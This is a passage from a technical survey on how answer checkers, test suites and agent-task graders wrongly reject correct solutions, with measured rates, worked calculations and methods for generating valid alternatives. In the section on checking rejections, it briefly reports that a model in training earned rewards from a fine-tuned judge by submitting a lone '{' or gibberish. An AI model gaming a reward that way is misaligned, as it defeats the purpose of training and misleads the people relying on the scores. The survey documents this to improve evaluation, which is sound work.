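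The last step compares the two answers. Some checkers compare the text, which fails for 0.5 and 1/2. Others evaluate both answers as numbers and allow a small difference. More elaborate ones use a computer algebra system, software that manipulates formulas, to test whether two expressions are equal. Even these depend on reading both answers correctly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a question about where the diagonals of a polygon cross. The reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four corners out of *n*. The checker rejected the model's answer, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, which is equal to C_n^4.

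### Generating forms of 448/15625

A question in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure if each has a one-in-five chance. The reference answer is 448/15625. Multiplying top and bottom by 64 gives 28,672/1,000,000, so the exact decimal is 0.028672. The rule-based checker and the judge model in the study by Cai and colleagues both rejected this decimal, but Math-Verify accepted it.

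The following procedure would have exposed the fault before any model attempted the question:

1. List the changes that this type of answer permits. A fraction can become a decimal, an unreduced fraction, a percentage or a number in scientific notation, and its LaTeX and punctuation can vary.
2. Produce the forms by rule. For formulas, a computer algebra system can expand, factor or rearrange the reference answer.
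3. Confirm that each form equals the reference, without using the checker or the library it relies on. If one algebra system both generates the forms and compares them, a bug in it may go unnoticed.
4. Remove the forms that the question forbids, and note the words that forbid them.
5. Add some near misses, which are wrong answers that look right. Otherwise a checker that accepts everything would get a perfect result.

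For numbers, the third step needs only exact arithmetic:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

reference = Fraction(448, 15625)
for text in ["0.028672", "896/31250", "2.8672e-2", "0.02867", "0.0287"]:
    print(text, Fraction(text) == reference)
```

The first three comparisons print `True` and the last two print `False`.

| Form | Equal to 448/15625? | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028672 | Yes | Correct, unless the question asks for a fraction |
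| 896/31250 | Yes | Correct, unless the question asks for lowest terms |
| 2.8672 × 10⁻² | Yes | Correct |
| 2.8672% | Yes | Correct |
| 35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ | Yes | Leave out, unless the question allows an unevaluated expression |
| 0.0286720000000001 | No, by 10⁻¹⁶ | Decide beforehand whether floating-point error is acceptable |
| 0.02867 | No | Near miss |
| 0.0287 | No | Near miss |

The islands question doesn't restrict the form of the answer. If it asked for four decimal places, 0.0287 would be correct and 448/15625 would not. The form with the stray final digit is realistic, since it appears as program output in the response that Cai and colleagues reproduce, just before the model gives 0.028672 as its final answer.

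Near misses show how much error a checker tolerates. One checker that Xin tested allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000. It would accept 0.02867, which is off by about 0.7 in 10,000, but reject 0.0287, which is off by nearly 10 in 10,000. It would also accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. When Xin gave this checker whole numbers that were wrong by one, it rejected all of them for reference answers below 10,000 and accepted all of them for reference answers of 10,000 or more.

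### Sets, intervals, units and records

The same steps work for other types of answer, though the permitted changes differ.

| Type | Reference answer | Another correct form | Near miss | Instruction that would forbid the other form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set | {1, 2, 3} | {3, 1, 2} | {1, 2} | List the values in increasing order |
| Interval | (2, ∞) | *x* > 2 | *x* ≥ 2 | Use interval notation |
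| Quantity | 3 hours | 180 minutes | 180 hours | Answer in hours |
| Formula | (*x* + 1)² | *x*² + 2*x* + 1 | *x*² + 1 | Give the factored form |
| Phrase | United States | the USA | United Kingdom | Copy the name exactly as the passage gives it |
| Record | {"city": "Oslo", "days": 3} | {"days": 3, "city": "Oslo"} | {"city": "Oslo", "days": 4} | Put the city first |

Tests of unit conversion need a wrong answer that has the right number but the wrong unit. If the reference answer is 3 hours, a checker that deletes units before comparing the numbers will reject 180 minutes and accept 3 minutes. Huang and colleagues show the same problem with angles, where a checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. For records, the list of changes should also include leaving out a field that has a default value, which is common in calls to software tools.

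Phrases are the hardest type because no calculation can confirm that two of them mean the same thing, so someone has to read them alongside the question. They also cause many false rejections. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the false rejections in their audit by cause, the most common was ordinary language in either the reference answer or the response. Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as an inequality in place of an interval, came third.

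### Four checkers on 31,266 equivalent forms

Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from mathematics datasets. This produced 31,266 forms that were certain to equal the reference. Xin also generated wrong answers and forms whose correctness depends on the instructions, such as boxed answers or answers with added units. Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts.

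Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of equivalent form it is supposed to handle, so the reported acceptance rates of 53.8% to 95.2% are not "on identical inputs", although Xin describes them that way. One checker's rate covers 22,953 forms and another's covers all 31,266. Xin also gives the rejection rates for the excluded forms, so readers can calculate acceptance for the full set.

| Checker | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 forms |
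|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Cascade (text, then numbers, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |

When all the checkers are compared on the same forms, the one in the last row is no better than the cascade, and the gap between the best and worst checkers is slightly wider than the published gap. Whether the exclusions are fair depends on the task. Excluding sets is reasonable if no question has a set as its answer. But if some do, a model in training gets no reward for correct answers that the checker rejects, whether or not the checker's documentation mentions sets.

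The cascade never rejected a correct form outright, but it crashed on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Crashes should have their own column in the results, because the fix is usually in the code that reads the answer, not the rule that compares it. If the training system gives no reward after a crash, each crash on a correct form also counts as a false rejection.

### Why the generated rate isn't realistic

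Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration wrongly rejected 37.2% of the forms with changed whitespace or punctuation and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Whitespace and punctuation changes still account for 93.0% of its false rejections, and sets for 3.8%, because Xin generated 15,704 forms of the first kind and only 634 of the second. The 93.0% depends heavily on which changes Xin chose and how many reference answers each one applied to.

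A realistic rate weights each form by how often solvers use it. Suppose 95% of a solver's correct answers have the same form as the reference and all of them pass. Another 3% differ in whitespace or punctuation, 1% are rewritten sets, and 1% use different LaTeX brackets, which this checker rejects 18.7% of the time. The false-negative rate is then

0.95 × 0% + 0.03 × 37.2% + 0.01 × 37.5% + 0.01 × 18.7% = 1.7%.

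The rejection rate over all the generated forms is 20.1%. The weights are invented, but they show how large the difference can be. Even the rate for a single kind of change may need adjusting. For example, if a system extracts the contents of a box for comparison, a full stop can cause a rejection only when it is inside the box.

Xin acknowledges that real solvers don't use these forms equally often, but also calls the results a lower bound on the false-negative rates "near 38%" reported for real model outputs. The results aren't a lower bound on that figure, because the 38% is the share of rejections that were wrong in the audit by Xu and colleagues, not a false-negative rate. A rate over generated forms can also be higher than the real one, as in the calculation above, or lower, if solvers often use a form that nobody generated.

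### Rates on answers that models wrote

Answers from a real solver already contain each form as often as the solver produces it. Huang and colleagues ran three rule-based checkers on answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct by comparing them with the reference answers. They repeated the test on a set of general-science questions. The paper reports recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so the table lists 100% minus recall, the share rejected.

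| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 53% |

The ranges that Gupta and Joshi quote come from these measurements. The introduction to the original paper gives only VERL's average recall, 86%, as though it applied to rule-based checkers in general. VERL mostly compares text, and the other two checkers do considerably better.

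The labels seem accurate enough to support these differences. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators with a kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was slightly lower, at 0.91, for general science and Skywork-OR1, the two sets with the highest false-negative rates. Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from reasoning models, about 8% on average, than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the checkers misjudge.

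Cai and colleagues report a marginal rate of 10.4% (52 of 500 answers to MATH-500). Converting this to a false-negative rate requires the number of correct answers, which they don't publish. However, they report elsewhere in the paper that the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 52.0% on this benchmark before training. If that score came from the same checker, the checker accepted about 260 of the 500 answers. It accepted no wrong ones, so about 260 + 52 = 312 were correct, and the false-negative rate was 52/312, or 16.7%. This is approximate because the 52.0% is an average over repeated attempts, but it fits the earlier limit of at most 332 correct answers. It is also two to three times the rates in the MATH column above, though it is for a different checker and a solver that had not yet had any reinforcement learning in the study.

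The 226,000 rejected answers in the audit by Xu and colleagues were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 95,000 problems. For 40,000 of these problems (42.1%), at least one rejection was wrong. Among problems from one source, CN_K12, more than half of the rejections were wrong. The researchers read 200 of the answers that both of their judge models had called correct and found only one that was incorrect. Few of the 87,000 answers that the audit counted as correct are therefore likely to be incorrect, but the check doesn't show how many correct answers the judges missed.

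Xu and colleagues also followed two models through training and found that the checker wrongly rejected around 20% of all attempts. By the end, it had wrongly rejected at least one attempt on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other. They suggest that this share rose because the models were trying new forms of answer. They may be right, but the share is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

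### Checking a sample of the rejections

Sending every rejected answer to a judge model can recover some of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about 3 percentage points in mathematics, and at least 94% of the accepted answers were still correct. In training, however, a model learned to exploit one judge that they had fine-tuned for the job, earning rewards by submitting a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The wrong answers used to test a judge should therefore include nonsense as well as plausible mistakes.

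For measurement, a judge or a person can check a random sample of the rejections without affecting any rewards. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training this way. If the checker accepts *P* answers, and a check of a fraction *q* of its rejections finds *a* correct ones, then

false-negative rate ≈ (*a*/*q*) ÷ (*a*/*q* + *P*).

Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and a person reads 100 of the 400 rejections and finds 15 correct. Then *q* is 0.25, the estimated number of false rejections is 60, and the false rejection rate is 60/660, or 9.1%. The formula assumes that all accepted answers are correct. This is nearly true of the three rule-based checkers in the table above, as about 98% or more of the answers they accepted were right. Sorting the 15 answers by form shows which faults to repair first, and the generated forms can test whether each repair works.

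## Valid alternatives for repository changes and agent tasks

Producing ten correct fixes for one bug in a large codebase is much harder than writing 448/15625 in ten different ways. Benchmarks built from repositories usually supply only one correct fix per task, the one the project's developers made. Other people rarely fix the same bug independently, so there is no archive of independent solutions like those on the contest sites. AI systems have submitted many patches (proposed code changes) for the popular benchmarks, but often the only labels of their correctness come from the official tests, which are the graders being measured.

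In agent tasks, such as changing an order in a shop's database or a setting on a virtual computer, correctness often depends on the state in which the agent leaves the environment, and many sequences of actions can lead to an acceptable state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case from OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop-computer tasks, in which an agent did the job with shell commands but was marked as failing because it hadn't used the graphical interface. Two annotators reviewed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the benchmark's scripts had rejected. One found 37 wrong rejections and the other 35, with 34 in common.

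*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and concluded that the grader had wrongly rejected 16 of them, or 10.7%. These were 5 of 23 runs on WebArena (web browsing), 8 of 57 on OSWorld, 3 of 23 on VisualWebArena, and none of the 47 on the other two. These figures are shares of rejected runs, not false-negative rates.

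### Running the reference solution first

The check that takes the least effort is to run the grader on the reference solution, which should pass, and on the untouched starting code or environment, which should fail. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on 21,099 repository tasks from three published datasets and discarded 3,238 (15.3%) because the tests and the reference disagreed or wouldn't run.

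In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that asks agents to restore scientific software that no longer runs, or to build engineering and business programs from a written specification. While building and auditing it, they logged 28 defects in the graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

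Some of the defects were numerical tolerances that the reference met but a solver following the instructions could not. The researchers therefore added an "achievability probe", in which they solved every case by the method that the specification prescribes and recorded the resulting error. The first run found four tolerances that the prescribed methods didn't meet.

In another task, as in the word-count example, the expected answers came from the reference solution, so it passed even though it handled a delay in an industrial-control program differently from the specification's worked example. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs, one step earlier than the reference's. Their remedy is to work out some expected results by hand from the specification.

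When failed solutions agree with each other, it is generally a useful warning that the reference may be wrong. In one task, three models computed exactly the same foreign-currency figures, which contradicted the reference. The reference had used a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement doesn't prove the models right. In another task, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading code had not.

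The second half of the *Arctic-SWE* audit suggests how many faulty graders pass a reference run. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B examined the 17,861 tasks that had passed, writing trial patches and scoring them with the real grader. It rejected 4,028 because the tests were too strict or tested something other than what the issue (the bug report or feature request) asks for. It found that the tests for another 1,233 required behaviour the issue never mentions. Together these are 29% of the tasks that had passed.

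For the 1,233 tasks, the agent rewrote the issue to state what the tests require. This is often easier than loosening the tests, but it changes which solutions are correct. A pool of solutions collected under the old wording needs new labels, because some that were correct are now wrong.

### Constructing alternatives from the grader's conditions

With only one known solution, waiting for a different one to turn up isn't practical. It is more efficient to read the grader and write solutions that test its doubtful conditions:

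1. List everything the grader requires. For code, this includes the names it imports, the values, types, order and messages it checks, and the files it forbids a patch to change. For agent tasks, it includes the tools it permits, the form of each argument, and the parts of the final state it compares.
2. For each condition, quote the words in the specification that require it, or point to a convention in the existing code that leaves only one reasonable choice. Mark the rest as open.
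3. For each open condition, write a complete solution that violates it and satisfies everything the specification asks for.
4. For each required condition, write a solution that violates only that one.
5. Run both sets. A rejection in the set from step 3 is a false negative. The set from step 4 shows whether a later repair has made the grader too lenient.

Aggarwal and Hu use a version of the first three steps. They have language models list the conditions and describe a reasonable fix that would violate each open condition, without writing the fix. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, recommend testing both permitted variations and violations, but they didn't measure how well this works.

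The table shows the method applied to tasks from these two papers and from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Django is a web framework, pylint checks Python code, and SymPy does algebra.

| Task | Condition in the grader | What the task says | Alternative to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | A date field returns exactly `"0-0-0"` for an enormous year | The field should not crash | Return the submitted values, as the field does for other invalid dates |
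| django-11790 | A length limit is stored as the integer 255 | The web page should show the limit | Store the text `"255"`, which gives the same page |
| pylint-4661 | Data goes in the user's cache directory | Follow a standard that puts data in `~/.local/share` | Put it in `~/.local/share/pylint` |
| sympy-18199 | A function no longer has any of three faults | Describes one fault | Fix only that fault |
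| DNA analysis | A call states the type of mutation | The argument is optional and defaults to "insertion" | Leave it out |

Alternatives written this way can be ordinary. For django-16667, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 13 of 15 submitted patches added the new error to the code that already handled invalid dates. For pylint-4661, none of the 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu examined passes the original test.

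In agent tasks, both the answer and the route to it can vary. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents have enough evidence before they act. To check the grader, the researchers built valid runs that found the evidence by another search path, got the same fact from a different tool, or combined several partial observations. In other runs, they substituted evidence about the wrong entity or an outdated state, which the grader should reject. In the first audit, the grader rejected four valid runs. The researchers fixed the date-handling code responsible and repeated the whole audit before scoring any models.

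Altering the reference solution is less effective. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, then alter each reference patch in many ways. Three models voted on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the original, and any test that rejected an equivalent patch was too specific. After this step, the researchers still found by hand that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to the reference patch. An equivalent patch returns the same values as the reference, so the "0-0-0" test would accept all such patches.

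### Graders written by 19 models

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench, the largest collection of constructed alternatives for these kinds of tasks. It has 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Some ask for calls to software tools, some for changes to an environment such as a shop's database, and some for code repairs. For each task, a model receives the same instructions and environment that a solver would, and writes a program that grades solutions.

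The researchers then run that program on 4,993 solutions that its author has never seen and whose labels have passed six checks. The 1,566 correct solutions consist of the 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variants, which differ only in formatting or other irrelevant details, and 504 alternative implementations or paths. The other 3,427 contain ordinary mistakes or attempts to trick the grader.

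Nineteen models wrote graders using the same agent software. Depending on the model, the graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the incorrect ones. Every model's graders were better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. GPT-6-astra's graders had the best combined score, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of incorrect ones.

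Subtracting the acceptance figures from 100% gives non-acceptance rates of 29.8% to 78.9%. These include solutions whose grader crashed, timed out or was never delivered, but for most models, over three quarters of the unaccepted solutions were explicitly rejected.

The results depend heavily on the type of task. These are averages across the 19 models:

| Task type | Tasks | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
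|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State of an environment | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code changes | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The graders reject incorrect solutions at similar rates in all three rows, but the rates at which they accept correct ones vary widely. Every model's graders accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions to the environment tasks. For tool calls, the grader can often just compare function names and arguments. For the other two types, it may have to replay actions or run a repository's tests, which can fail in more ways.

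The benchmark also shows how much each kind of correct solution adds. The shares below come from the counts for the three models with the best combined scores:

| Author of the graders | Reference solutions accepted | Cosmetic variants accepted | Alternative implementations or paths accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 69% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 70% | 64% |

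The cosmetic variants did no worse than the reference solutions, so they added little information. The real alternatives were harder, though this may be partly because some tasks have more alternatives than others.

The graders, which were written without access to the reference solutions, also rejected around 30% of them. Running each grader on its reference solution would therefore have caught most of the bad graders. In a separate batch, GPT-6-astra wrote graders for all 222 tasks under each of four settings. In each setting, between 69 and 76 graders accepted no correct solution, nearly all of them all-reject graders, and another 16 to 23 accepted some correct solutions but not all. The reference solution alone would have exposed at least three quarters of the graders that rejected any correct solution, but exposing the rest may require an alternative solution.

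These counts may understate the number of faulty graders. Each task has about seven correct solutions, many of which are cosmetic variants. A grader that accepts all seven may still reject an eighth correct solution based on a different choice.

### Why self-tests missed the unjustified checks

Many of the models tested their graders on solutions they had written themselves, but this didn't prevent the false rejections. Yin and colleagues read the code and work logs of selected GPT-6-astra graders to find out why. In 16 graders, covering 12 tasks, they traced the rejections to an "unjustified check", their term for an over-specified check. Those 16 graders made 119 false rejections in total. The researchers chose graders that had failed, so the 16 illustrate how such checks arise but don't show how common they are.

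In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card, and the agent has to submit a card application and record the reason for closing the account. The grader that GPT-6-astra wrote rejects any run that uses a tool outside a permitted list, presumably to stop agents from making unrelated changes. The list omits a read-only tool for looking up the customer's past disputes, although the task's public list of tools includes it. All nine correct solutions in the benchmark use this tool, and the grader rejected all nine without replaying their actions.

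The model had written a correct solution to test its grader, but that solution didn't make the query either. The test also never finished, because the model had already used its 20 allowed runs in the environment. It submitted the grader anyway, and wrote in its final message that it had not completely tested whether the grader accepts correct work.

Seven other graders among the 16 were also written by people who never saw a correct solution pass. One of them grades a task about cancelling office items in an order. It identifies office items with a keyword list that omits headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

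Each of the remaining eight graders passed a correct solution during testing, but only one that its unjustified check allows. For a bug in Django, the grader rejects any patch that changes a file called `__init__.py`. The model tested it with a patch to `query.py`, fixed several technical problems, and stopped once its correct patch passed and its incorrect ones failed. The four correct patches in the benchmark all change `fields/__init__.py`, an ordinary source file, so the grader rejected them all. Testing more patches to `query.py` would not have revealed the problem.

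Testing with more incorrect patches wouldn't have helped either, because a wrong patch may violate both a real requirement and the unjustified one, and rejecting it makes the grader look sound. The restriction also brought no measurable benefit. GPT-6-astra wrote three other graders for the same Django task, and all three accept the four correct patches and still reject the ten incorrect ones.

Raising the model's reasoning effort didn't solve the problem. Acceptance of correct solutions rose by 2.8 points with one agent program and fell by 0.6 points with another. With the first program, the model exhausted its 20 runs on 77 of the 127 tasks that allow such runs, up from 4. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for testing the finished grader. Here too, someone other than the grader's author should use the list of open conditions to choose the test solutions.

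### Judging how far tests exceed the specification

Tracing conditions by hand through hundreds of repository tasks takes a long time. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, do it from the text alone. The models read the specification and the tests, but not the reference fix or the rest of the code, and score each task from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests check | Does every reasonable correct fix pass? |
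|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the specification describes, almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or order | No |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an arbitrary special value | No |

The method flags a task only if both models give it a 3 or 4.

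The researchers validated the method on tasks that people had already judged. On 206 tasks held out while they developed the instructions, the method, which requires both models to agree, flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with known over-specified tests (89%) and 4 of the 94 apparently sound tasks (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring agreement reduced false flags. These were clear cases, because human reviewers had singled out the faulty tasks and nearly every leading AI system solves the sound ones. The method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

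This method produced the figure mentioned earlier of 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks (117 of 500). It flagged 35% of the public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro (258 of 731), but this figure is less certain. The researchers had no SWE-bench Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the method wrongly flags sound tasks there. The method also caught only 78% of the known faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 97% of those from the original SWE-bench.

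The 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains some of this, since the flag rate rises from 13% for fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes to 58% for those estimated to take over an hour. But at each level of difficulty, the solve rate is more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks. Either the tests reject correct patches, or the models are flagging tasks that are hard for some reason the time estimates don't capture.

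### What it means to pass a relaxed test

To decide between these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and reran old patches. From the 30 submissions, they took 2,186 patches, covering 108 of the flagged tasks, that had failed the tests for the fix but had broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove only requirements that the specification leaves open. The new tests had to reject the unfixed code, accept the reference fix, and accept the patches that had passed before.

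The model produced usable tests for 93 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged. Under the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

Weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were too strict, so the 61% figure isn't necessarily the share of failed patches that were correct. The researchers therefore ran a control on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. Of 417 failed patches on these tasks, 120 (29%) passed the loosened tests.

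Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches, so the researchers read some from each. In four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so they were wrong even though they passed. A patch that passes a relaxed test may therefore still be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks.

The three conditions on the new tests stop a test from becoming stricter or accepting the unfixed code, but they don't otherwise limit how lenient it can be. For example, the relaxed test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any directory with "pylint" in its name, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

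The control still supports the flags to some extent, since the pass rate was 32 percentage points higher on flagged tasks than on control tasks (95% confidence interval 14 to 50 points). The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions for both groups, left out the earlier findings and allowed it to decline. It declined all 79 control tasks but loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, and 49% of the patches on flagged tasks then passed. This result is weaker than it looks, because the same model had helped choose the flagged tasks and may just have repeated its earlier judgement.

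Subtracting 29% from 61% doesn't give the share of failed patches that were correct either, because the forced changes were smaller (a median of 5 lines compared with 11) and most of the control passes came from a handful of tasks. To find the true share, someone would have to check a random sample of the 1,331 patches against the issues, and they may not be able to decide every case. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called PatchDiff, in which reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

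### OpenAI's audits and the false-negative rate

The best-known figures for faulty tests come from two audits by OpenAI. In the first, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found faulty tests in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a particular implementation. In another 26, such as sympy-18199, they check functions that the task description doesn't mention. The other 7 have different problems.

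OpenAI picked tasks that its own model kept failing, so over-specified tests are bound to be more common among the 138 than in the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues point out that estimating the overall share would require a representative sample. The audit does give a minimum of 16.4% (82 of 500 tasks), which assumes that the other 362 are all sound.

An automated filter checked all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks and marked 286 for closer review. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%. That estimate includes tasks whose tests are too weak and accept incomplete fixes, which is the opposite of rejecting correct work. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

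Both audits count tasks, so neither 59.4% nor 30% is a false-negative rate. The "false-negative rate of 10.6%" that Yu and colleagues report is also a share of tasks (53 of 500). Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a problematic new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

The data from Aggarwal and Hu do allow a rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Adding up the scores of the 30 submissions gives 11,162 patches that passed the original tests. If all of these were correct, and so were the 1,331 that passed only the relaxed tests, the false-negative rate was

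1,331 ÷ (1,331 + 11,162) = 10.7%.

If the control is a fair guide and only 32% of the 2,186 failed patches were correct, the tests wrongly rejected about 700 patches, a rate of 5.9% (700 ÷ 11,862). Both this rate and the 10.7% would be higher if some of the 11,162 patches that passed were wrong. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches in a similar collection, and removing a fifth here would raise the 10.7% to about 13%. Correct patches that failed even the relaxed tests, or that failed on tasks nobody flagged, would raise the rate further.

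The false rejections are concentrated in the 117 flagged tasks. On these tasks, the 30 submissions produced about 1,090 passing patches in 3,510 attempts (31%). By the same calculation, the original tests rejected between 39% and 55% of the correct patches for these tasks.

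## Confirming that a solution is correct without asking the grader

The accuracy of a measured false-negative rate depends on the labels. If a wrong solution gets into the pool of solutions labeled correct and the grader rejects it, the measured rate goes up even though the grader was right. Leaving out a correct solution that the grader would reject hides a real error. Every practical label source makes both kinds of mistake, though not equally often.

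### What each label source can miss

| Label source | How a wrong solution gets into the pool | How a correct solution gets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or exhaustive check | The formal statement or the checked inputs cover less than the specification | Nobody manages to prove it, or the statement fixes a choice that the specification leaves open |
| Official judge's verdict | No official test triggers its fault | The official checker has a bug |
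| Separate test suite | No test triggers its fault | The suite compares outputs with a single reference |
| Slow but simple program | It fails only on inputs too large for the slow program, or both programs misread the task | It makes a permitted choice that the simple program doesn't |
| Agreement among solutions | Most of the solutions share its mistake | It makes a permitted choice that most don't |
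| Expert review | The reviewer overlooks a subtle bug | An unfamiliar approach looks wrong |

Exhaustive checking leaves the least room for error, but few tasks allow it. Chen and colleagues could use it for their word-list tasks because each task gave 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so a short script could find every word that fit the rule. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it proves a formal statement that someone translated from prose, and the translation may be wrong.

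Official verdicts are available in bulk and are mostly right. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often AtCoder accepts faulty submissions. They gave coding agents each problem's statement and one accepted human solution, and had them write up to 50 test inputs. They then ran 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems on those inputs. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty submissions (2.9%), and the tests of five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). These figures are minimums for the sample, and they aren't rates for the whole site because the sample included only the first 200 accepted C++ submissions to each problem.

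Such faults can be obvious once someone reads the code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that got full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. After solving the problem, the program runs a pointless loop whose number of steps is the square of the size of the largest group of cows with the same strategy. If all 200,000 cows have the same strategy, the loop takes 40 billion steps and exceeds the time limit.

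Where no official judge exists, people often use a separate test suite. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded HumanEval into HumanEval+, raising the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the exercises under the original tests and 76.2% under the larger suite, so about 14% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong (12.2 ÷ 88.4).

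The reference solutions had faults too. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164, compared the old versions with the new, and found defects in 18. One faulty solution, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. Any test suite that took its expected outputs from that program could have failed correct solutions. HumanEval+ is much better, but Chen and colleagues, who used it for their labels, caution that it still doesn't determine whether two programs are equivalent.

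A slow but simple program is hard to get wrong, so it is a good check on a complicated fast solution. Zhou and colleagues used this check to screen new contest problems invented by a language model. The model wrote an efficient solution and a brute-force one for each problem. They kept a problem only if the two programs gave consistent answers on every test on which the brute-force program finished in time. This removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct efficient solution from 86% to 94%.

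If the 27% is a share of all the problems, the screening also discarded many that had correct efficient solutions. Of every 100 problems, 86 had a correct efficient solution before screening. The screening kept 73 problems, about 69 of which had one, so about 17 of the 27 discarded problems did too. The 6% error among the remaining problems may come partly from large inputs that the brute-force program couldn't finish, and partly from the model misreading its own problem the same way twice.

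### Agreement among several solutions

The least demanding method is to run several solutions on the same input and take the most common output as correct. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to label tests for invented contest problems, which have no official tests. They also measured its error rate on 500 real problems with known outputs. With eight solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, 5.27% of the outputs taken as correct were wrong.

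Adding more solutions to the vote barely reduced the error, from 5.61% with four solutions to 4.87% with sixteen. If the solutions made mistakes independently, the error should have fallen much faster. Suppose each solution is wrong on a random 20% of inputs, and wrong solutions always give the same wrong output, which is the worst case for a vote. A majority vote among nine solutions would then be wrong on 2.0% of inputs, and one among seventeen would be wrong on 0.3%.

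Now suppose every solution makes the same mistake on 5% of inputs. The vote is then wrong on at least 5% of inputs, however many solutions take part. Wu and colleagues' results look much more like this second case. On problems from the contest site CodeChef, the error was 7.2% whether four, eight or sixteen solutions voted. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same kind of lower limit on error from a statistical model of shared errors, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models.

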